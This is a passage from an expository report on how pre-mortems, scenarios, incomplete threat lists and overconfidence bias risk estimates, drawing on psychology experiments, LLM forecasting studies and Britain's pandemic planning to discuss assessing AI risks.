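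The subtitle of Keysor and colleagues' paper mentions group brainstorming, but neither of their experiments compared the pre-mortem with ordinary brainstorming. In the second, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion, and the effects on confidence did not differ detectably. (The printed test statistic and p-value do not match, although neither would be significant.) With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from discussion. Keysor and colleagues also conclude that the method improved idea generation, but they measured only confidence and how well the students thought they understood the plan.

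A fall in confidence improves calibration only if confidence was too high. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Suppose that 60% of filters like the invented company's withstand outside testers, and that a pre-mortem lowers everyone's confidence by 20 percentage points. A team that began at 90% ends at 70%, and its error shrinks from 30 points to 10. But a team that began at 65% ends at 45%, so its error grows from 5 points to 15 and it now overstates the danger. An experimenter who recorded only confidence would report the same success for both teams.

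Researchers can check this with AI coding agents, programs in which a language model carries out software tasks, because tests show whether each solution works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and then had the same models estimate the chance that each solution was correct. One version asked for an ordinary review, and another told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Looking for bugs directed attention to failure much as a pre-mortem does, but the model did not have to assume that the solution had failed.

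| Model | Solutions that worked | Average confidence after ordinary review | Fall in confidence after bug search, working solutions | Fall in confidence after bug search, faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 8 points | 16 points |

After searching for bugs, GPT-5.2 Codex lost almost as much confidence in its good solutions as in its bad ones. Its calibration improved because it had been far too confident, but the search didn't help it tell which solutions would fail. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates reduced the average gap between confidence and success to 1 point, compared with 30 points after the bug search. The other two models lost more confidence in their bad solutions than in their good ones, as they should after a useful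 critique, but neither difference was statistically significant with only 100 tasks.

A model's confidence can also fall too low. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude to estimate its chances of success during tasks. Its average confidence was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while its true success rate was 27%. Its confidence also fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so the decline would have misled anyone who treated it as a warning.

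### Better risks and better plans

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) tested the quality of what people wrote. According to *The premortem*, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

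A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility and each change for creativity and usefulness, without knowing which method a team had used. Items counted as good only if they scored above 70 on both scales. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed more effective changes. The plan came from a real case in which the planners had missed some improbable but potentially catastrophic problems, and the pre-mortem teams identified more of these.

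Of the experiments with people, this one came closest to measuring accuracy. But its comparison with the real case counted the dangers that teams found and not their false alarms, and a case with known failures cannot show how many imaginary ones the method would add to a sound plan. The teams also did not have to estimate how probable each risk was. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so the sample was only 17 to 25 teams.

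In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) tested what teams did after planning as well as what they wrote. In a field experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six exercises with strict time limits. They used a pre-mortem before half the exercises and the standard military way of checking a plan before the rest. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. *Premortem light* (2016), which appears to be an earlier summary of the same experiment, reports 48 cadets and adds that the plans were better. Fouls result from how a team acts, so they are better evidence of improvement than a change in a confidence rating. However, the cadets learned within minutes whether their plan had worked, while an AI developer might wait years to find out whether its safeguards were adequate.

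Peabody also compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case method in the laboratory, a harder test than comparing it with doing nothing. In one experiment, 72 people used one of the two methods to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task. The methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced, but the reasons and solutions fell into different categories. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those using the pre-mortem gave more reasons. Groups also produced more solutions than individuals with either method. The pre-mortem may therefore help more than the worst-case method when people don't know a plan well, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and Peabody counted and sorted the reasons without testing whether they were right.

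Reports from workplaces are favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run American government energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The reviewers concluded that the method was much better at identifying risks. They had chosen to study it because the site already credited it with greatly improving risk identification, so a favourable conclusion was likely from the start.

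None of these experiments with people tested the pre-mortem on AI risk. The nearest was Keysor and colleagues' email about passwords, which concerned an ordinary security problem. A Harvard pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism was an exercise, not a controlled trial. The gap matters because the torpedo engineers had long experience of similar equipment, which might have improved the reasons they gave. People imagining what a new AI model might do have much less experience, and the experiments do not show whether a pre-mortem would help them produce more good reasons or just more reasons.

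### After the list of reasons

A list of dangers protects people only if someone acts on it. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, measured both the reasons people gave and whether they acted afterwards. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total.

- 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, for payment.
- 708 predicted fantasy football results, also for payment.
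- 615 set themselves health goals.
- 85 in the pilot predicted how many of 20 anagrams they would solve.

The researchers compared the pre-mortem with imagining a good result, imagining a result without being told whether it was good or bad, and doing nothing, though not every study made all three comparisons. People who did a pre-mortem were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined a good result. But they blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. Gandhi and colleagues report no results on accuracy, though the basketball and football predictions could have been scored against the real games.

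For a basketball fan, blaming bad luck may be correct, since the fan can't stop a player from getting injured. The same habit would do more damage in a company that can change its own plan. Staff might write that thieves stole the model or that a competitor forced an early release, and leave out that their own managers had cut the security budget. McDermott's version, which also asks people what they themselves could do, might counteract this. Gandhi's participants also worked on their own predictions and goals, so her results provide little evidence about Klein's main claim that the method helps team members voice doubts about a shared plan.

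In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins's experiment, the students' confidence rose again after they wrote down solutions. It rose most in the pre-mortem group, perhaps partly because that group had lost the most confidence and so had the most to regain. A rise is reasonable if the solutions are good and somebody will carry them out, but the students had only written theirs down.

Suppose the invented company's pre-mortem finds ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance of ruining the release. The chance of avoiding all ten is about 60%. The staff think of a fix for each problem that would halve its probability. Carrying out all ten fixes would raise the chance of success to about 78%, and the staff leave the meeting feeling 78% confident. If the company then carries out only three of the fixes, the chance is about 65%. Anyone who is still 78% confident is complacent, because they know about the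 ten problems and could easily find out that seven have not been fixed. A company that had never held the meeting would have no list of fixes to reassure it.

A team can identify a weakness in its plan during a pre-mortem, think of a remedy and still leave the plan largely unchanged. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) that held pre-mortems early in year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most teams thought of solutions to such problems, but surprisingly few revised their plans to make the game simpler. The study had no comparison group, so the teams might have simplified their games even less without a pre-mortem.

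In an unpublished 2019 manuscript, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, Klein, Sonkin and Johnson complained about the misuse of Klein's method on Wall Street. The experiments suggest some ways a firm could weaken a pre-mortem. It could ask for possible risks without asking people to imagine that the plan has failed, or stop once everyone has suggested a fix. It could also hold the meeting after promising customers a release date, when staff can still list reasons the plan might fail but can no longer easily change it. The firm would then have a record that it had considered failure, which its directors might take as evidence that the plan was safer.

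### Pre-mortem prompts for language models

Researchers can easily test a pre-mortem on language models, using many forecasts with known answers. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a basic request for a forecast, including a pre-mortem. Four models from 2024, now several generations old, answered 100 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as elections, conflict and the weather. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

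The models' average scores were between about 0.21 and 0.23, and the pre-mortem improved them by only 0.008, well within what chance could produce. A simpler analysis gave an improvement of 0.013, which was significant only before the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested. In the same analysis, two prompts that asked how often similar events had happened in the past improved scores slightly more, and their effects remained significant after the correction. A prompt that combined a pre-mortem with other hypothetical scenarios had no significant effect either.

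The pre-mortem also moved forecasts slightly further from 50% on average, so it did not make the models more hesitant. The wording may explain this. In the pre-mortem section of one of the combined prompts, the researchers told the model to imagine that the event had definitely happened and then that it definitely hadn't. Participants in Klein's version imagine only failure, so the result doesn't show how a one-sided pre-mortem would affect a model's estimates.

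In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify in advance the cruxes of a set of forecasts, meaning the factual questions on which the forecasts disagree and whose answers could change the conclusion. In one of their 11 prompts, a pre-mortem, they told the model to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low, and to work back to the facts that explained the error. They sent each prompt five times for each of 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

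They then compared the predicted cruxes with the real ones, which they had extracted from about 30 separate forecasts that another model made for each question. A program grouped similar cruxes. Only 39.9% of the groups contained both predicted and real cruxes, compared with 70.9% expected if the labels were shuffled at random, so the predictions matched the real disagreements less often than chance. For example, when the question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the predicted cruxes included the general issue of whether it had enough cash. The forecasts also disagreed over more specific evidence, such as a rival airline's bankruptcy and a standard accounting score for financial distress.

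This is a poor result for asking a model to list the important uncertainties in advance, but Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to all 11 prompts, so the pre-mortem may have done better or worse than the rest. The model that predicted the cruxes had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts. Repeating the predictions changed the size of the shortfall by about ten points. The researchers measured agreement between two sets of questions, not forecast accuracy, and none of the 15 Metaculus questions was about AI.

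Prompts of this kind have done better at finding faults in a plan. *SIMMER* (2026) tests whether language models write plans with hidden faults, which cause trouble only at a later step. A prompt that made GPT-5.4 run through a set of checks before writing each plan reduced failures by an average of 1.48 across 100 tasks, including 0.58 of the hidden kind. The checks specified what sort of fault to look for, which an ordinary pre-mortem does not. *PreFlect* (2026), which describes AI agents that criticise their plans before acting, warns that such criticism can become too speculative without guidance. To provide that guidance, a model compares past successes with past failures and gives the agent a list of common planning errors. A developer could make such a list for coding mistakes, which are plentiful, but it has few past disasters to draw on for the most serious risks.

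## Experiments on scenarios and the judged likelihood of disaster

Carpenter and colleagues propose that insurance underwriters read a story about an AI disaster before estimating how likely such a disaster is. Psychologists have tested the effect of such stories since the 1970s. In many of their experiments, people judged an event more likely after reading a detailed story or a list of examples than when they considered the event on its own. People who read an incomplete list of dangers tended to err the other way and underestimate the missing ones.

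### Detailed stories

An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. A deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California is also a deadly flood in North America, so a deadly North American flood must be at least as likely. In April 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 245 Canadian students. Some estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Others estimated the chance that a Californian earthquake would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

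Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among 115 forecasters, most of them professional analysts, whom they questioned at a conference in Istanbul that July. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break at 0.47%. Each group saw only one of the statements, so, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group cannot have thought it was being asked about a break without an invasion.

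The extra detail seems to raise the judged likelihood by supplying a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, only 29% made the same mistake.

Suppose the invented company asks some underwriters for the yearly chance that criminals will use its model to shut down a regional power grid, and they answer 1 in 1,000. It asks other underwriters for the chance that criminals will bribe an engineer, copy the model, strip out its safeguards and then shut down the grid. If the added story raised estimates in the same proportion as the invasion raised the forecasters', this second group would answer about 3.4 in 1,000. With damage of $20 billion, the expected loss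 would rise from $20 million a year to $67 million. But criminals could also attack the grid without bribing anyone. If bribery accounts for half of all such attacks, the first group's answer implies an expected loss of $10 million a year from the attack in the story, and the second group's $67 million is almost seven times as high.

The two answers can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Perhaps 1 in 1,000 was too low because the first group never thought of bribery. In that case the story would have corrected an underestimate, even if it also led the second group to overstate the danger. The company could find out more by asking the second group for the chance of a grid attack by any route, which must be at least as high as the answer it already gave.

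Some psychologists object that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and that people who choose the detailed statement may just mean that it makes a more believable story. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule this out with a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose one of three sequences of rolls of a die with coloured faces, and would win $25 if their sequence came up. One sequence was another with an extra roll added at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, because its mix of colours looked more typical of the die. Misunderstood words can't explain that result, though they may explain some of the others.

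Asking for counts makes the mistake less common. In a version of the health survey that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks than for men who had had heart attacks. The share fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students also had to say how many were over 55. An underwriter could similarly imagine 10,000 years like the next one and say in how many of them criminals would use AI to shut down a grid, and in how many of those they would have bribed an engineer first. Tversky and Kahneman chose questions they expected to produce the fallacy, so their percentages do not show how often it occurs in real risk assessments.

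Stories can make safety look too likely as well. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who reason from scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A manager at the invented company can easily describe a successful release, in which the filter works, the vetting keeps criminals out and the monitoring team catches anyone who gets through. There is no comparable single story of failure, even though the ten small problems in the company's pre-mortem together gave the release a 40% chance of failing.

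### Lists of parts

A list can raise an estimate without telling a story at all. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If A is the description someone is judging and B is the alternative, then:

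Judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Breaking a description into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. Unpacking may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to ones they already knew about.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each to estimate the chance of one outcome.

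| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen to the patient, so the estimates should add up to 100%. They add up to more, so as a whole they must be too high. All four were also higher than the frequencies in published studies.

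The same thing could happen if an AI developer asked a different specialist about each threat. Suppose one group of experts estimates a 10% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will do over $1 billion of damage within five years. The developer then asks a banking specialist about attacks on banks, a hospital specialist about attacks on hospitals, and so on.

- Banks: 4%
- Hospitals: 4%
- Power companies: 3%
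- Telephone networks: 3%
- Everything else: 4%

These estimates add up to 18%. The sum slightly overstates the chance of at least one attack, because several kinds could happen in the same five years. If the kinds are independent, the chance is about 17%. A regulator whose threshold for intervening was 15% would intervene on the specialists' figures but not on the first group's.

In support theory's terms, the first group might have had one unit of support for an attack and nine for no attack, which gives 10%. If the list of targets doubles the support for an attack, the probability becomes 2/11, or 18%. The developer could also list ways five years might pass without a major attack. Defenders might use the same models to repair their software, police might break up the main gangs, and criminals might find that fraud pays better. If this second list doubled the support for no attack, the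 estimate would return to 10%, but an organisation that lists only threats leaves this side of the question unpacked.

Unpacking can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and asked whether they would order a brain scan. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% would have ordered one. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% would have. Both versions included the same symptoms and a statement that many diagnoses were possible.

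Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared general descriptions with versions that named particular examples, and did not find the increase in judged likelihood that support theory predicts. In related experiments, naming typical examples made no difference and naming unusual ones lowered the estimate, perhaps because people then thought mostly about the unusual ones. So a list of AI disasters won't necessarily inflate an estimate. Readers might well judge cyberattacks less likely if the list began with a model taking over a dam than if it just said "cyberattacks".

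### Incomplete fault trees

Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that branch from an accident or other failure to its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing, using a tree for a car that wouldn't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that the full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

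Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have assigned all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of them. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same task.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | What "other" should have received | What it received |
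|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. Measured against people who saw the full tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", while students with the same shortened tree moved about 16%. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by an incomplete list, though they still did not fully adjust for it.

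The instructions had warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Stating in a company's risk report that its list of threats is not exhaustive may therefore do little good, because people can know that a list is incomplete and still not think of what is missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main problem was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

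In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason than people who saw the full one. A polished list of threats can therefore be reassuring even when it is incomplete. Suppose the true expected loss from the invented company's model is $100 million a year, and its risk report covers threats that account for $53 million of that. If the directors accept the $53 million and allow 14% of the total for everything else, as the first group of students did, they will estimate a total of about $62 million. They may feel they have been careful because they added a margin.

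Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A company with a large cybersecurity team might divide hacking into six branches on its list of threats and give biology only one. Readers could then overestimate the danger from hacking and underestimate the danger from biology and from everything the list left out.

Redelmeier and colleagues showed that naming more possibilities changes the estimates for those already on a list. They asked 59 hospital doctors to judge the likely diagnosis for a woman with abdominal pain. When the list named only two diagnoses, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. When it named three more, those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, and the estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. They advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare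 possibilities described in similar detail. For an AI developer, that would mean comparing "theft by a bribed employee" with other specific ways of losing control of a model, not with "all other security failures".

### Imagining an outcome

All these experiments added or removed details, but imagining an event may be enough to change a forecast. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but their forecasts were no different from the others'.

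Carroll's second experiment gave less clear results. He asked 93 students to imagine a successful college football team having either a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Because all the students imagined one outcome or the other, the experiment also can't show how much imagining changed either group's predictions.

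A company that wants to estimate how likely a disaster is, as well as identify what might cause it, would do best to collect the estimates before the pre-mortem or from people who did not attend. If staff spend ten minutes imagining a disastrous release and then estimate how likely it is, nobody can tell how much the exercise influenced their estimates.

Some disasters are also easier to imagine than others. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told Americans that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, then asked them to estimate the annual deaths from each of 40 other causes. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought tornadoes killed 564 people a year, when the true figure was about 99, and strokes about 7,100, when it was about 209,000. The overestimated causes tended to be dramatic, while the underestimated ones usually killed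 one person at a time. By analogy, people might overestimate AI-assisted attacks on power grids and underestimate AI-assisted fraud, which is much more common but less dramatic.

### One scenario or several

Scenario planners usually write several stories so that nobody treats one as a prediction. They also hope that contrasting futures will make people less sure of themselves. People are often far too confident. In studies that Slovic and colleagues review, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent,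 the chance of this would have been less than 1%.

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it is, which offsets people's habit of ruling such futures out. In his experiments, students who worked with several scenarios tended to give wider ranges afterwards.

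People can become more confident in their forecasts even as they widen the ranges they give. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, measured confidence and ranges separately. Reading scenarios made people more confident whether they read one or several, and contrasting scenarios also widened their ranges. A company's directors could therefore read three scenarios, accept that losses might be anywhere between $10 million and $1 billion, and trust the analysis more than before. An organisation that recorded only the ranges would miss this rise in confidence, while recording only confidence would suggest that the scenarios had made people less aware of the uncertainty.

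Scenarios can also change which option people prefer. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that experts' opinion of a long-term investment rose or fell according to how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered. That is reasonable if the scenario contains something they had overlooked, but it also gives whoever chooses the scenarios some control over the decision. If the invented company's directors read only about thieves copying the model, they will probably favour spending on security over spending on a better filter. Meissner and Wulf (2013) had a more encouraging result: scenario planning made students less easily swayed by how a choice was worded. This improved the students' decision process, but the experiment did not test whether scenarios make estimates of rare disasters more accurate.

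### Overconfidence among national security officials

The largest of these studies, and one of the most recent, is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, most of whom were attending advanced military colleges. They made over 63,000 estimates of the chance that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. One such statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

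The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They knew something about the subjects, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. According to Friedman, 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain.

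He randomly chose some officials to read a short text before they began, explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The text included a graph of this overconfidence and took two minutes to read on average. The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. This is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution, so the training did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey only once, and the effect may not last.

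Friedman also tested how the wording of a question affected the answers. For 280 questions, he wrote two opposite versions and gave each official one of them at random. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. They added up to 110% on average, and the total was over 100% for 244 of the 280 pairs. Officials tended to believe whichever statement they were asked about, perhaps because it is easier to think of reasons why something is true than reasons why it is false.

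This conflicts with support theory, which predicts that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes will add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others for the chance that he would die there. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. These answers may fit the theory better because the students could picture either outcome equally easily, whereas an official who reads about Boko Haram's victims may give less thought to those of ISIS.

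For AI risk, this bias could lead to overstatement or complacency, depending on the question. Suppose the invented company asks half of a panel whether its filter will withstand outside testers, and the average answer is 62%. It asks the other half whether the testers will get round the filter, and the average answer is 48%. The company would have put the chance of failure at 38% if it had asked only the first question, and at 48% if it had asked only the second. Asking both reveals the inconsistency. Dividing each answer by their total of 110% makes them consistent, though not necessarily right, and gives a chance of failure of about 44%. Friedman recommends judging several possibilities at once instead of one on its own.

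His results are weaker evidence about formal risk assessments than about first impressions. The officials answered dozens of survey questions quickly and alone, without research or discussion. Other researchers examined 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts had been underconfident. An AI developer that spends months on a risk assessment may be more like the analysts than the officials. But first impressions often influence later judgements, and the officials were even more overconfident on questions about the future than on questions of fact.

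The officials' errors about ordinary facts also don't apply directly to rare disasters. Statements they gave a 10% chance of being true were true about three times as often as they expected, but the survey contained many true statements, whereas most imagined disasters never happen. There would be no basis for multiplying a company's 1 in 1,000 estimate by three.

### Language models as forecasters

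Murray and colleagues had language models play experts in their cyber study, so it matters whether models react to scenarios as people do. In the same experiment in which they tested a pre-mortem, Schoenegger and colleagues also asked models to analyse hypothetical scenarios before forecasting. This improved the average Brier score by 0.007. Another prompt, which had the models break the event into parts, made the score worse by 0.007. Neither change was statistically significant.

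A warning against overconfidence made no difference either, although the officials had benefited from a similar one. The models had less overconfidence to correct, since with the basic prompt their forecasts were on average only 13 percentage points away from 50% and their scores were already better than 0.250. A more elaborate procedure does not necessarily produce a better estimate. The only two prompts with clear effects made the forecasts worse. One of them told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of revising probabilities based on evidence, and it worsened the average score by 0.030.

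Schoenegger and colleagues gave the models every question in full and changed only the advice on how to think about it, whereas Tversky and Kahneman changed the event by adding an invasion or an earthquake. A developer that uses models in place of experts could repeat Tversky and Kahneman's experiment at little expense by asking one set of fresh copies for the chance of a grid attack, and another set for the chance of a grid attack that begins with a bribed engineer. If the second figure were higher, the developer would know not to use either one in its risk model without further checks.

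## The record of worst-case planning in other fields

No real attack has matched the ones invented for the American terrorism-insurance data call, so nobody knows how accurate the insurers' loss estimates were. In three other cases, a real event soon tested the planning: Britain's preparations for pandemics, the European bank stress tests of July 2010 and the safety assessment of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

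These three cases are well documented because a disaster or public controversy led to an official inquiry, or because regulators published their figures. An accident that planners prevent rarely leads to an inquiry, so the cases are not a random sample and can't show how often such exercises fail. They do show how particular assumptions led to particular mistakes.

### Britain's pandemic planning

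British planners based their reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza on the pandemics of the 20th century. According to a planning document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, up to 50% of the population could fall ill, and up to 2.5% of those people could die. For a population of about 60 million, that means:

60 million × 50% × 2.5% = 750,000 deaths

The document acknowledged that such high rates of illness and death were relatively unlikely to occur together, and that combining them could be misleading. It still recommended the total for national planning. If each rate had a 1 in 20 chance of being that high, the chance of both would be 1 in 400 if the two were unrelated and 1 in 20 if they always rose together. A minister can't tell from the figure of 750,000 which of these is closer to the truth.

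In April 2009, a new influenza virus, H1N1 or swine flu, reached Britain. On 16 July, the government issued a new reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the response, recorded 457 known deaths in the UK by 18 March 2010, so the planning figure was about 140 times as high.

The gap arose partly because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Many had no symptoms and never saw a doctor, which made the death rate very hard to calculate. If doctors know of 1,000 cases and 10 of those patients die, the death rate appears to be 1%. If another 99,000 people had the virus undetected, the true rate is 0.01%. Many people also turned out to have some immunity already. The government's advisers cut the planning figure sharply in the autumn, as better data arrived.

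The figure of 65,000 deaths described the scale of emergency that hospitals, councils and other services should be ready for, not what the government expected. England's Chief Medical Officer took care to explain this to journalists, but many people still got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. The officials and scientists whom Hine asked generally agreed that the term "reasonable worst case" was unhelpful, because it makes an extremely unlikely event sound fairly likely.

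The modellers also produced real forecasts. Once they had data from the first wave of infections, their forecasts for the second were very accurate, but the government never used them in public. Publishing a forecast beside each planning figure would have made the difference between the two much easier to understand.

The figure of 65,000 deaths would have been far too high as a forecast, but it is harder to judge as a planning figure, because a low death toll doesn't show that a high one was implausible in July, when the data were poor. Some of the people Hine interviewed objected to the method, arguing that if planners choose the most pessimistic value for every factor, the combined result becomes extremely unlikely. Hine asked the government to set up a group to review the method, but did not recommend a different one.

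The pandemic response cost £1.2 billion, more than half of which went on preparations such as vaccine contracts and drug stockpiles, according to Williams's (2010) report on the review. Hine considered the response proportionate. Whether it was worth the money depends on how likely the worst case was. Suppose the response would have halved the 65,000 deaths in that scenario. Counting only that scenario, the cost for each death the government could expect to prevent would be about £370,000 if the worst case had a 10% chance of happening, and £3.7 million if it had a 1% chance. Hine thought ministers should make a conscious choice early in a pandemic between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely one while watching events closely.

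Britain was also unprepared for its own worst case. In May 2009, the Home Office checked whether services in England and Wales could handle the bodies. Planning for 55,000 deaths was progressing, but plans for 210,000 to 315,000 had gaps, which grew as the number approached 750,000. By August, every region had a plan for up to 65,000 deaths, less than a tenth of the original worst case. Under other guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), local planners were to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 deaths and expect national help beyond that. Hine warned that the national plan should not imply that services could cope with many thousands more deaths than they were equipped for.

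Covid-19 exposed a different weakness, because it came from a coronavirus and Britain had planned for influenza. The official inquiry criticised this in its first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024). A summary for hospital managers, NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024), lists five flaws that the inquiry found in the assessment of risk:

- Planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
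- They concentrated on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.
- They did not adequately consider how one emergency could set off others.
- They failed to appreciate long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment of risk closely enough to the plan for dealing with it.

The design of the influenza scenario may have contributed to the neglect of prevention. The scenario made no allowance for government action, so half the population could fall ill regardless. Planners who start from that assumption will count hospital beds and burial plots, but they have little reason to prepare for mass testing or contact tracing.

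The scenario's death toll of 750,000 was high enough, since Covid-19 killed far fewer people in Britain. A higher figure would only have led to more planning for influenza. Planners had evidence before 2020 that influenza was not the only threat, because SARS, another coronavirus, had spread to several countries in 2003. Given the evidence they had, planning so narrowly was complacent.

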